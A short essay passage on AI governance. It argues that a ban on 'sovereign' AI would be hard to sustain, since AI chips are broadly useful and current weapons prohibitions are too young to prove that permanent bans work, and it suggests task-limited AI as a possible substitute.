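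A ban is easier to sustain when people give up little by obeying it. Manufacturers could phase out the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer because they had substitutes, and few people outside the military have any use for nerve gas. AI chips, however, are useful in almost every business, and the same chips can be used in a hospital or a forbidden project. If task-limited AI supplies nearly everything people want, it could be the substitute that makes a ban on sovereigns tolerable. Many people would still have reasons to loosen the limits slightly, and each small change might look harmless.

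None of these prohibitions is old enough to show that a permanent one is possible. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 and the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975. Even the 81 years without a nuclear attack are weaker evidence than they seem, because if the yearly risk had been 3.6 per cent throughout, there would have been about a one in twenty chance of no attack in that time.
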